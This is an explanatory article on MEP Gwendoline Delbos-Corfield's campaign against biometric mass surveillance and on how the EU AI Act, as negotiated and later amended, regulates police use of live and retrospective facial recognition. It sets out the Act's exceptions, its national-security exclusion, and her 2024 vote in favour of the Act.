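# Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield and the AI Act deal on biometric surveillance

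## Delbos-Corfield and the ban that Parliament asked for

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which negotiators settled on 8 December 2023, bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places but allows exceptions. The digital-rights network EDRi considers these exceptions wide in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024). Six months before the deal, the European Parliament had voted for a ban on live use with no exceptions. Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, a French Green member of the Parliament from July 2019 to July 2024, had campaigned for the EU to outlaw biometric surveillance of public places, and the deal gave her only part of what she wanted.

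Delbos-Corfield was born in Solihull, England, in 1977 and rose through local politics in the French Alps. She was a councillor in Grenoble from 2008 to 2014 and in the Rhône-Alpes region from 2010 to 2015, and she held posts in the French and European Green parties, according to *Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield for Vice-President of the European Parliament*, a profile by Greens/EFA, her parliamentary group of Green and regionalist parties. In Parliament she worked mainly on constitutional affairs, women's rights and the rule of law. As standing rapporteur on Hungary, she led Parliament's work on the state of democracy there, and she sat on the committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware. The profile lists her as a substitute on the civil liberties committee (LIBE), which deals with policing and shared responsibility for the AI Act with the internal market committee (IMCO).

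### What the ban was about

Remote biometric identification uses a database to identify people at a distance, usually by their faces, without their participation. For example, a camera films a street, and software finds each face in the picture, reduces it to a set of measurements, and compares these with stored measurements, such as those of people on a police watch list. If two sets are close enough, the system raises an alert. Unlocking a phone is different because the phone compares one face with one stored face, and its owner is cooperating.

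To find one wanted person in a crowd, the system has to process everyone else in it too. Campaigners therefore use the term "biometric mass surveillance" for biometric monitoring that covers everyone present, not only suspects. The places at issue include streets and parks, but EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) also counts shopping centres, libraries, sports venues and anywhere else the public can enter, even if they need a ticket.

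Real-time identification happens as people pass the camera or almost immediately afterwards, so police can send an officer after someone within minutes. In retrospective identification, which the Act calls "post-remote", police run the same comparison later on recorded footage. This is too slow for a chase, but it lets police search any footage that has been stored, such as a recording of a demonstration a month earlier. Much of the bargaining over the Act was about treating these two uses differently.

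### Her campaign before the deal

Delbos-Corfield took up the subject in her first year. Parltrack's *8 Oral questions of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD*, part of a database of Parliament's records, lists a March 2020 question on facial recognition and identification in publicly accessible spaces. It was a joint question, also listed in Parltrack's *12 Oral questions of Marisa MATIAS*, which covers a Portuguese member of the left-wing group. Parltrack's *96 Plenary speeches of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD* records that she spoke on 19 October 2020 in a plenary debate on digital services and the ethics of AI. She was not yet the public face of Greens/EFA on the issue. When the group held a webinar in December 2020 to call for a ban, Patrick Breyer, a German member from the Pirate Party, was scheduled to open it and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, to close it, according to the programme in Greens/EFA's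 *The Risks of Discrimination of Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020).

Delbos-Corfield explained her reasoning most clearly in *Reinforce rights, not racism*, an undated conversation with Laurence Meyer of the Digital Freedom Fund, held after the Commission had proposed the AI Act. They began with discrimination. Delbos-Corfield cited a study in which commercial face-analysis programs erred on more than 34% of darker-skinned women and on less than 0.8% of light-skinned men. Those programs were guessing people's gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a watch list, so the figures are better evidence of whom developers build such software for than of how often the police would stop the wrong person. Meyer added that accuracy would not solve the problem. London's police had put many young Black men on a database called the Gang Matrix without ever accusing them of a crime,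 and a system that recognised them perfectly would only help the police watch them more closely.

Delbos-Corfield also worried about who would control the technology. She pointed to Hungary, where the government was restricting the lives of LGBTIQ+ people, and to Belgrade, which she thought might become the first European city to be fully covered by facial recognition. She said the technology would let autocratic governments track their opponents and minorities. This argument would hold even if the systems made no errors, because greater accuracy would make them more useful to such governments. It also fits her existing work on Hungary and on spyware. She objected, too, to EU money paying for a biometric identity system in Senegal and surveillance drones in Niger. She ended by saying that the EU had "a real opportunity" to outlaw the practice and should take it now.

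The group meanwhile commissioned research. *Biometric & Behavioural Mass Surveillance in EU Member States* (Greens/EFA, 2021) surveyed what governments were already doing. A legal study, *Impacts of the use of biometric and behavioural mass surveillance technologies* (Greens/EFA, 2022), followed on 2 February 2022, and the group names Delbos-Corfield as the member responsible for it. The study found that public authorities had produced no evidence that the technology worked, and it recommended that states ban biometric recognition at least in publicly accessible places. In June 2022 she and Matias signed another question, on the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, in which tax officials relying partly on an algorithm had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

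Her most visible intervention of 2023 concerned her own country. On 17 March, some forty MEPs from five groups, and a few who belonged to none, wrote to the French National Assembly about the bill for the Paris Olympics. Greens/EFA's *Vote to stop a future of biometric mass surveillance in Europe* (2023) lists her name second, after Breyer's. The signatories asked the deputies to remove Article 7, which gave a legal basis to cameras with algorithms that detect suspicious events in public. Such cameras look for behaviour and need not identify anyone, so the objection went beyond remote biometric identification. The MEPs argued that people who feel watched change how they act, that nobody had shown the cameras to be effective, and that France was pre-empting a law still being negotiated in Brussels. The French parliament nevertheless passed the bill on 12 April, and it took effect on 19 May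 with the camera experiment included, according to LDH's *Médaille d'or de la surveillance pour la France* (2024), an article from the French human rights league.

She came closer to making law on facial recognition with Prüm II, a bill on the automated exchange of police data between member states. It lets police forces search one another's facial images as well as fingerprints and DNA. She was shadow rapporteur, the member who follows and negotiates a bill for a political group, and tabled 83 amendments, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD related to 2021/0410(COD)*. Parltrack's *25 Shadow reports of Gwendoline DELBOS-CORFIELD* dates the committee's report to 26 May 2023. The committee backed the bill by 42 votes to 10 with one abstention, according to European Interest's *Police cooperation*.

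### Three positions on one ban

An EU law of this kind starts with a proposal from the Commission. Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states vote, then each settle on their own version. Small teams from the three institutions trade concessions clause by clause in closed meetings called trilogues until they reach a provisional agreement, which Parliament and the Council must both approve. Parliament's vote in June 2023 therefore set its opening position for these talks. It did not bind anyone outside Parliament, and Parliament's own negotiators could concede parts of it.

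The Commission's 2021 proposal banned the police from using live identification in public places, except to search for a missing person, locate a suspect in a serious crime, or prevent a terrorist threat. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU's data protection supervisor, thought this too weak and asked for a complete ban, as Biometric Update's *European data protection regulator argues biometric surveillance restrictions not strong enough* reported.

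Parliament moved towards his view in stages. In October 2021 members voted to keep a call for a ban in a non-binding report on police use of AI, as covered in Biometric Update's *European Parliament wants to keep option for biometrics surveillance ban*. A majority for a ban in the Act itself formed in September 2022, when the liberal group Renew joined the Greens and the Socialists & Democrats (S&D). Dragoş Tudorache, the Romanian liberal who steered the bill jointly with the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, had opposed a ban earlier that year, and Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* treats his change of mind as a U-turn. In December 2022, however, the Council's ministers agreed a text that EDRi saw as weakening even the Commission's ban, despite dissent from Germany and reportedly Austria.

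### The debate and vote of June 2023

The committees' text reached plenary with no exceptions for live use. Shortly before the vote, the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and Parliament's largest, tabled amendments to restore the Commission's exceptions. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’* reports that this surprised the other groups, because the EPP had lost a separate vote on the point in committee on 11 May and the compromise already included a concession to it, allowing retrospective identification with a court's permission.

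Members who defended the exceptions on 13 June mostly argued that speed mattered. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch member of the EPP, told the chamber that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours, according to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023). His Spanish colleague Javier Zarzalejos complained that opponents kept invoking China to close down a legitimate discussion about security in European states under the rule of law. Others in the group stressed that a court would have to authorise each use. EPP members were less consistent about the scope of the exceptions. Andreas Schwab spoke of two, for missing children and for terrorism, while Geoffroy Didier added a third, far larger category of suspects in offences carrying at least three years in prison.

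Breyer argued that a narrow exception would not limit surveillance, because judges have thousands of people on wanted lists at any moment and there would always be a reason to keep the cameras scanning. He also asserted that the technology had never caught a terrorist and that up to 99% of its alerts were false, without giving a source for either claim. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, expected criminals to learn how to fool the cameras and innocent people to suffer from the errors. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, reminded Schwab that Russian police had used facial recognition to pull people out of the metro for political reasons, and that they too had acted under criminal law. Opposition also came from the right. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group, wanted both live and retrospective identification banned because, he said, exceptions always grow. Some liberals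 leaned towards the EPP's position. One of them, the Estonian Andrus Ansip, argued in a written statement for allowing live use in the gravest cases with a court's permission.

Benifei replied at the end that the committees' text already let the police act "when the worst happens", since a judge could allow them to search recorded footage for the perpetrators of crimes already committed. That is a fair answer for tracing an offender after the event, but it does little for Lenaers's abducted child, who has to be found quickly. Lenaers had no answer to Breyer either, because limiting the purposes of a search does not reduce the number of faces a camera has to scan.

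Delbos-Corfield did not speak in this debate or file a written statement. Her speech that week came a day later, in the debate on Pegasus spyware. She also did not explain her vote on the Act in writing. The official list of her written explanations, *Explications de vote écrites*, has two entries, both from 2021, on a Hungarian anti-LGBTIQ law and on the European arrest warrant.

On 14 June Parliament rejected all the EPP's amendments on real-time identification and adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* gives these totals without names, so it does not show how Delbos-Corfield voted. The position banned real-time identification in public places outright, and banned retrospective identification unless a court authorised it. Members also voted to ban predictive policing, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition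 databases, and emotion recognition by police and border guards and in workplaces and schools.

The Greens/EFA group celebrated that day with a press release, *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies*, which said members had voted to "fully ban biometric mass surveillance in Europe's public spaces". This was accurate for live cameras but overstated the ban for recorded footage, given the route through the courts. Van Sparrentak had been more exact the day before, when she told the chamber that the group wanted a ban on "real time" facial recognition in public space.

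The press release quotes van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky rather than Delbos-Corfield because they did the work. They were the group's shadow rapporteurs on the Act, van Sparrentak in IMCO and Lagodinsky in LIBE, and van Sparrentak spoke of spending a year and a half and hundreds of hours negotiating. Parltrack lists 25 reports that Delbos-Corfield shadowed during her term, not including the AI Act. She had campaigned for the ban from outside the negotiating team and had no seat in the trilogue that opened on the evening of the vote.

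## What the deal lets police do

The trilogue opened in June 2023, and its decisive meeting began on Wednesday 6 December. Negotiators talked for 22 hours, into Thursday, and provisionally settled the rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. On Friday, after 32 hours of talks, they were still arguing about police use of remote biometric identification, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. Parliament wanted to ban it, while the Council wanted to give the police more freedom.

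Parliament's side was divided. In *The Member States' Wish List*, a report for the German site netzpolitik.org, Henning relays accounts that Tudorache supported the Council's demands for a time while Benifei resisted them, before Parliament's team agreed on a list of counter-demands. Henning also published the text the Council put forward during the meeting. Comparing that text with the adopted law gives a fair idea of what each side won.

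### Live identification

Article 5 of the Act bans the police from using real-time identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, whether present or foreseeable;
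- finding or identifying someone suspected of an offence on a list in Annex II, if that offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

The four-year threshold in *Article 5*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to the longest sentence a court could impose, so the suspect may face a much shorter one. Annex II narrows the exception more than the threshold does. Its 16 entries include terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, sabotage and environmental crime. The Commission's 2021 proposal covered 32 kinds of offence and set the threshold at three years.

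Police can use these exceptions only if their member state passes a law allowing it. That law may cover all three purposes or only some, and all the listed offences or only a few. The state must send it to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it. Without such a law, the full ban applies, so opponents of live facial recognition who lost in Brussels can still try to block or limit it in their national parliaments.

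The ban is also narrower than Parliament's version because it covers only law enforcement. The EU's general data protection law applies instead to a shop or stadium that scans faces for its own purposes. Ordinary identity checks fall outside the ban too. According to *Recital 33*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, officers need no prior authorisation under the Act to identify someone in front of them who refuses to give their name or cannot, for instance after an accident.

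### A robbery suspect at the station

Suppose the police want to scan a city's main railway station for a named man suspected of armed robbery. The suspected crime qualifies because Annex II lists "organised or armed robbery", though a mugging by a lone, unarmed man would not.

1. They check that their country has passed a law allowing live identification of suspects, that this law covers armed robbery, and that the maximum sentence is at least four years.
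2. They complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, which sets out whom the system will affect, what harm it could do and how they will respond if something goes wrong. They also register the system in an EU database, in a section closed to the public.
3. They apply to a judge, or to an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding. The application has to show, with objective evidence, that the scan is necessary and proportionate. It also has to limit the time, the place and the people sought. An informant's tip that the man takes the last train on Fridays might justify two Friday evenings at one station, but hardly a month of scanning across the network.
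4. They prepare the watch list. Recital 34, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, calls for a reference database appropriate to each use, and Article 5 allows the system only to confirm the identity of the person targeted. On a strict reading, the police cannot add everyone else they happen to be looking for.
5. They run the scan. If the system raises an alert, an officer has to establish who the man is by other means, because the police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on him solely on the system's output.
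6. They notify the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and the data protection authority. Both report to the Commission every year.

In an urgent case, such as a tip that comes in twenty minutes before a train leaves, the police may start scanning at once and apply for authorisation within 24 hours. They may also register the system afterwards, but they must have completed the impact assessment beforehand. The Council's text would have let them postpone the assessment too and given them 48 hours to apply.

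Meanwhile the system has measured the faces of thousands of other passengers. If the judge refuses an urgent application, the police must stop the scan immediately and delete all its data. Under Recital 35, also in DATUREX's copy, this includes the images the system captured as well as any matches. The recital exempts material that the police acquired in accordance with other laws, so the station's ordinary security recordings might not have to be deleted.

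If the judge approves the scan, Article 5 sets no deadline for deleting the facial data of passengers who matched nobody, though it requires immediate deletion if the judge refuses. After an approved scan, national law and the EU's directive on police data require police to delete the data once it is no longer needed.

### Recorded footage

If the man has already left and the police want to search last week's recordings for him, Article 26(10) applies, which is given in full in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It treats retrospective identification as a high-risk use of AI, which is lawful under looser conditions than live scanning.

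Under Article 26(10), the police can search for a person suspected or convicted of any criminal offence, with no list of qualifying offences and no minimum sentence. They need authorisation either beforehand or within 48 hours. A judge can give it, or an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. For live scanning, Article 5 requires an administrative authority to be "independent", a word that Article 26(10) does not use.

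Police need no authorisation to make an initial identification of a possible suspect, provided they rely on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If a camera records a stranger breaking a shop window during a demonstration, officers can run that face through a database to find a name without approval. They need approval only for further searches, such as tracing the person through other footage. Putting a name to an unknown face is one of the most obvious reasons for police to want this technology, so the exemption probably covers much of its everyday use.

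Some limits apply to every search. The police may not use the system in an untargeted way, with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a specific missing person. They must record each use in the case file and report on their use every year. If the authority refuses permission, they must stop and delete the personal data connected with the search. Member states may adopt stricter laws. The wording on threats is still open to dispute, because it covers a "genuine and foreseeable" threat of any criminal offence, and some offence is often foreseeable before a large protest.

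### National security

None of these conditions applies to a system that a state uses exclusively for national security. Article 2(3) excludes these systems from the Act, along with military and defence systems, regardless of who operates them. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the exclusion also covers the prohibited practices. An intelligence service, or a police unit doing the same work, could therefore scan a station for a suspected foreign agent without any of the six steps above.

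France had fought for this exclusion for more than a year. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) reconstructs the campaign from more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and from interviews with people who had been at the negotiations. Investigate Europe, a team of reporters, published the investigation on 22 January 2025 with eight partner outlets, including Disclose in France. According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position. A source on Parliament's side said this was one of the toughest battles of the negotiations and that Parliament lost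 it.

The documents also show that governments tried to widen the exceptions for ordinary policing. In late November 2023, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a longer list of offences, and Greece wanted prisons and border zones exempt from any ban. On 24 November, France wrote to the Council that it was very important to be able to search for people who expressed a religious belief or political opinion, for example by wearing a badge, when they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

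A week after publication, Ugo Bernalicis, a deputy of the left-wing party La France insoumise, raised Disclose's findings with the government in parliament. He cited a Disclose source who said that only France had asked for a total exclusion. The foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, did not deny the lobbying. He replied that national security was the responsibility of member states and that EU institutions should not regulate it, according to the Assemblée nationale's record, *Directive européenne sur l’intelligence artificielle*. He also argued that parts of the Act would have left Europe dependent on American and Chinese tools.

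The scope of the exclusion is less certain than the investigation suggests. Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could now freely aim AI surveillance at climate protests if they have national security concerns. But Article 2(3) requires that a system be used "exclusively" for excluded purposes such as national security. Under the Act's preamble, a national security system becomes subject to the rules again once anyone uses it for law enforcement or public security, which would normally include policing a march. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told the reporters that the EU's Court of Justice interprets the national security exception very narrowly and expects states to justify relying on it. However, governments initially decide what counts as national security, often in secret, and someone would have to learn of the surveillance before they could challenge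 it in court.

### From the announcement to the final text

The European Parliament's press release announcing the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, described narrower powers than police eventually got. It said police would need "prior judicial authorisation" and mentioned neither administrative authorities nor a procedure for urgent cases. It limited the terrorism exception to a "specific and present" threat, whereas the law also covers a foreseeable one. The press release also left out missing people and non-terrorist threats to life, which the law covers.

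The press release probably left out some of these details because it was a summary. The Council's text from the trilogue already contained the urgent procedure, the threats to life and the word "foreseeable", so they were not added later. The difference in the rules on recorded footage is harder to explain that way. The press release limited retrospective identification to the targeted search for someone convicted or suspected of a "serious crime", but the adopted law says "a criminal offence".

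On 22 December 2023, the Council, then under Spain's presidency, circulated a full legal text of the Act. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had negotiated the Act for the Renew group, protested in January that the text allowed police to use retrospective facial recognition without a court's approval, which the negotiators had not agreed to. Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’* reports that she called it an "attack on civil rights". Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reports that she blamed the Spanish presidency for departing from the deal on crucial points. The adopted Article 26(10) supports much of her complaint. It requires authorisation for most targeted searches, but an administrative authority can grant it, and the initial identification of a suspect needs none.

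Other changes favoured Parliament. The Council's list of offences had 19 entries, and the final list dropped computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. The Council wanted only the "results and outputs" of an unauthorised live scan to be deleted, but the law requires all the data to be deleted. Under the Council's text, police using such a system on recorded footage would only have had to notify the authorities, so even the weakened authorisation rule was a gain for Parliament.

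The member states accepted the text on 2 February 2024. The Commission then reminded them in a statement that they could adopt stricter rules on facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*. On 13 March Parliament adopted a position that replaced its amendments of June 2023, according to the resolution in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

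| | Parliament's position, June 2023 | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification | Banned in public places for all users, with no exceptions | Banned for law enforcement, with three exceptions that need a national law and authorisation |
| Recorded footage | Banned, except with a court's permission in serious criminal cases | Lawful for targeted searches over any offence; a judicial or administrative authority must approve, except for a suspect's initial identification |
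| National security | No exclusion; only military systems fell outside the Act | Systems used exclusively for national security fall outside the Act |

### The rules in practice

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published guidelines on the prohibited practices, with examples of what each ban does and does not cover. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but national regulators rely on them. Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), for example, based its overview *Prohibited practices* on them.

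The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation added two prohibitions to Article 5, one on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent and one on those that produce child sexual abuse material. Its preamble gives no other reason for amending Article 5. The regulation also changed Article 2, but not the paragraph on national security.

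It did, however, postpone the rules on recorded footage. Article 26 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and will now apply to biometric systems from 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in service by December 2027 comply. The authorisation rule that Hahn thought too weak does not yet apply. For now, data protection law and each country's own laws govern police searches of recordings.

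This matters for a dispute that broke out in Italy the same month over the government's draft decree to implement the Act. *Riconoscimento facciale, la commissione Affari europei della Camera ha rinviato il voto* (Pace, 2026) reports that the draft let police use AI video surveillance to identify suspects after a crime, with recordings kept for up to seven days and tamper-proof logs for five years. The draft also allowed remote identification in the gravest cases, such as terrorism or a missing person, with judicial authorisation.

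*Riconoscimento facciale con l'IA, il governo accelera ma Pd e M5S insorgono* (Barbera, 2026) reports that the Democratic Party and the Five Star Movement, both in opposition, objected that the system would collect biometric data in advance from people whom nobody suspected of anything. The objection exposes a weakness in the Act's distinction between live and retrospective use. If software measures every face as it passes but compares the measurements with a watch list only after a crime, the identification happens later, and a government can argue that the looser rules for retrospective use apply, even though everyone who passed has had their face measured.

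On 30 July the European affairs committee of the Chamber of Deputies postponed its vote on the draft. A Commission spokesperson said the same day that the EU did not want AI tracking people's daily movements in public places and that the Act contained "a clear ban" on this, as Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026) reported. This summary was loose, because the ban has three exceptions. Government sources answered that Italy would continue to respect EU law.

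The committee approved its opinion a few days later, after the opposition had walked out. It wanted a "competent magistrate" to authorise live use (Cinelli, *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera*, 2026). On 4 August the cabinet adopted the decree with changes (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia*, 2026). According to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), the new safeguards included checks by both a prosecutor and a judge and a ban on permanent biometric archives, and images were still to be deleted after seven days. Vinciguerra's *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026) adds that the data protection authority gained a stronger role and that the government narrowed the use of facial recognition after a crime but left the basic scheme in place.

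## Her response, her vote and her group's verdict

Delbos-Corfield made no statement in Parliament on the December deal or on the text of March 2024, and no comment by her on either has surfaced elsewhere. Parltrack lists eight plenary debates in which she spoke between the deal and the final vote, mostly on her usual subjects, such as Hungary, media freedom in Greece and the rule of law. On 12 March 2024, when Parliament debated the AI Act, she spoke on cross-border associations. The European Parliament's record of the AI Act debate contains no speech or written statement by her, and she filed no written explanation of her vote the next day.

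One of the eight speeches concerned the police and facial recognition. On 7 February 2024 she spoke in English for Greens/EFA on Prüm II, the police data bill she had shadowed. The speech appears in the European Parliament's *Automatinis keitimasis duomenimis policijos bendradarbiavimo srityje („Priumas II“) (diskusijos)* (2024), the Lithuanian edition of the verbatim record. She did not mention the AI Act, so the speech does not show her verdict on the deal, but it is the best dated evidence of what she thought about police use of facial images while the Act was awaiting its votes.

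Under the older system, police had to query each member state separately. Prüm II adds police records to the data and introduces a central router, so one search covers all member states. Delbos-Corfield objected that nobody had shown the older system to be necessary or proportionate. She said the new one would let police search personal data "before even any crime has been committed", in the name of prevention, and that the searches would reach suspects and sometimes victims as well as convicted criminals. She said police in France arrested people merely for attending a protest and then entered them in the database. She doubted that the regulation would survive a challenge at the EU's Court of Justice, and warned that "the lack of safeguards and the expansion of facial recognition" endangered privacy.

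The bill's supporters answered some of these objections. Ylva Johansson, the commissioner for home affairs, said that a facial image was often the only lead the police had. Paul Tang, a Dutch Socialist, said that a biometric expert would have to check a match before any data was exchanged, and that data protection authorities would assess each national database before it joined the network. He said this second check dealt with databases containing the biometric data of innocent people, "like we have seen in France and Slovenia". Tang thereby conceded much of Delbos-Corfield's complaint about France, though he thought the bill had solved the problem. Parliament approved the regulation the next day by 451 votes to 94, with 10 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Automated data exchange for police cooperation (‘Prüm II’)*.

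Her point about databases also matters for the AI Act. The Act restricts how police search for a face, but other laws largely determine whose photographs they may keep. The Act requires no authorisation for a suspect's initial identification, so it would often allow police to run an unknown protester's face through the Prüm network without asking a judge.

### The votes of February and March 2024

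The LIBE and IMCO committees jointly approved the AI Act on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* gives the totals but not how each member voted. Delbos-Corfield was a substitute on LIBE, and substitutes vote when a full member from their group is absent. It is unconfirmed whether she took part.

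On 13 March Delbos-Corfield voted for the Act. The European Parliament's official roll call lists her among the 523 members in favour, with 46 against and 49 abstaining. Members can correct the record after a vote, but she made no correction.

Her group voted 58 to 6 in favour, with no abstentions and 8 members not voting. The six against were the group's four Pirates, Patrick Breyer and the Czechs Markéta Gregorová, Marcel Kolaja and Mikuláš Peksa, and two French Greens, Benoît Biteau and Damien Carême. Delbos-Corfield, also a French Green, therefore voted differently from two members of her own delegation. After the committee vote, the Pirates' European party had complained that governments had won the chance to introduce mass surveillance with "defective facial recognition technology", according to Agence Europe's *European Pirate Party believes that Member States have been given too much*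 (2024). Five weeks before the group's vote, on Prüm II, Delbos-Corfield had told the chamber that "the Greens and the Pirates" shared the same concerns.

Delbos-Corfield voted in favour although she had campaigned for a ban. She gave no reason, and one cannot be inferred from her vote. Members voted on Amendment 808, which contained the whole negotiated law, including the rules on chatbots, medical software and recruitment tools. They could not use that vote to accept the rest of the law and reject the exceptions for the police.

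Members with opposite views of facial recognition voted the same way. Jean-Lin Lacapelle, a French member of the far-right ID group, told the chamber he was pleased that police could use AI to look for abducted people and to investigate the risk of Islamist attacks. Both he and Sergey Lagodinsky, who had wanted a complete ban, voted for the Act. Delbos-Corfield's vote therefore does not show that she approved of the exceptions, or that she shared Lagodinsky's reasons for tolerating them.

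### The group's verdict

Lagodinsky, who had negotiated the Act for the Greens in LIBE, admitted in the debate of 12 March that it was weaker than the regulation Parliament had wanted. He said he would have "loved to see" a complete ban on biometric facial recognition and a comprehensive ban on using AI to observe people's behaviour. He nevertheless thought the law "much better" than none, which he described as an AI Wild West. The gains he listed included the ban on emotion recognition directed at students and employees, the fundamental rights assessments, environmental obligations and the rules for foundation models. He also said that indiscriminate mass surveillance was no longer possible.

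His comparison with the Wild West fits foundation models better than police cameras. The EU's directive on police data already required biometric processing to be strictly necessary, and member states had their own laws. For cameras, the Act added a default ban and conditions for lifting it. The ban on emotion recognition was also narrower than the one Parliament had voted for in June 2023, which had covered the police and border guards as well.

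The deal's lack of a ban on observing behaviour was a direct loss for Delbos-Corfield's own campaign. In 2023 she asked French deputies to reject the Olympic cameras. Even a ban on live identification with no exceptions would not have covered these cameras, because they detect behaviour rather than identify people.

Kim van Sparrentak, the group's negotiator in IMCO, was more upbeat. She told the chamber she was proud of the "clear limits" on predictive policing and on facial recognition in public space. In June 2023 she had spoken of a ban on live facial recognition, but the deal only limited it. She would have liked "stronger bans closing every loophole", and she promised to keep fighting for them. She also called the 38 hours of talks in December "ridiculous" and thanked the staff who had sat through them.

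Van Sparrentak promised that nobody would again be classified as a criminal or a fraudster "purely based on a calculation". She was probably alluding to the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, about which Delbos-Corfield had co-signed a question in 2022. The word "purely" limits this promise considerably, because a police force can usually point to other information besides the software's score. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital-rights organisation Access Now, had been harsher the day after the deal. In a post reproduced in the European AI & Society Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, he wrote that the latest leaked wording of the ban on predictive policing was too vague to outlaw any existing system.

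In the title of its press release after the vote, Greens/EFA welcomed a "historic step towards ethical AI governance". It could no longer claim a full ban on biometric mass surveillance in public spaces, as it had in a June 2023 headline. The group had lost on the point Delbos-Corfield had campaigned for, but those of its members who voted still supported the law by more than nine to one. Renew was about equally favourable, with 80 of its 89 voting members in favour and seven, including Svenja Hahn, abstaining, according to figures compiled from the European Parliament's records. The Left cast 21 of the 46 votes against, more than any other group.

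### Breyer's case against the exceptions

Breyer used his minute in the debate to describe a Europe where cameras scan every face on the street and anyone may be arrested because of a mistaken match. There, software reports unusual behaviour to the police, and officials use facial analysis to accuse people of lying. He said that the Act prohibited none of these technologies for governments, and that it set out in detail how to introduce a surveillance state instead of protecting people from one.

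He was right about the cameras that report behaviour, as Lagodinsky's own regrets confirm. He was also largely right about lie detection, since the ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and schools, not police interviews or border checks. He overstated his case on live facial recognition. The Act does prohibit police from using it, and a force that scanned a street without a national law and an authorisation would be breaking EU law, although the authorisation can be briefly delayed in urgent cases.

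Breyer's more serious argument, which he had made in June 2023, is that the police would always have someone to look for. He pointed out that more than 6,000 people are wanted under European arrest warrants, in which a court in one member state asks the others to arrest someone and hand them over. Any of these people might be in any city, so the search for them could justify permanent scanning.

The possibility that a fugitive might be in any city should not be enough to make a scan of a particular city necessary. An arrest warrant does not satisfy Article 5 by itself. States can issue one for offences much less serious than those in Annex II, and even for a listed offence the police have to justify the particular place and time. If a judge applies the conditions as written, 6,000 warrants could lead to 6,000 applications, but most would fail for lack of any clue about where the person is.

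A rough calculation shows how much depends on that judge. Suppose, generously to Breyer, that all 6,000 people qualify, every country has passed the necessary law, and each search leads to one order a year for two evenings at one station. That makes 12,000 station-evenings a year, or about 33 stations across the EU on any given evening, which is far from permanent scanning. If judges instead accepted thinner evidence and approved a month at ten stations for each person, the same 6,000 people would keep the cameras running at almost 5,000 stations every day.

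The figures are invented, but the Act does not specify any. Article 5 limits each authorisation to what is strictly necessary, but it sets no maximum number of days and no cap on consecutive authorisations. The authority granting them need not be a court, and the police will usually be the only party presenting evidence. Breyer's conclusion therefore does not follow from the number of warrants, but it could come true through a series of lenient decisions that each look reasonable on their own. The annual reports to the Commission should reveal such a pattern, but only after the cameras have scanned many people.

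### Whether the deal prevented mass surveillance

Hahn, who had negotiated for Renew, took the opposite view on the day after the deal. "We succeeded in preventing biometric mass surveillance," she said in Reuters' *EU clinches deal on landmark AI Act* (2023), describing the talks as an uphill battle. In January, she complained that the written text was an attack on civil rights, Biometric Update reported. In March, she told the chamber that Parliament had been unable to win a ban on live biometric surveillance against the member states' resistance but had put up important legal hurdles, and she then abstained.

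Her March description is the most accurate of the three and is close to van Sparrentak's "clear limits". Other supporters were less careful. Fabio Massimo Castaldo, an Italian in the Renew group, listed biometric facial recognition among the uses the Act would forbid, without mentioning exceptions. Brando Benifei, who had defended the full ban in June 2023, listed the prohibitions Parliament had secured but left out live facial recognition.

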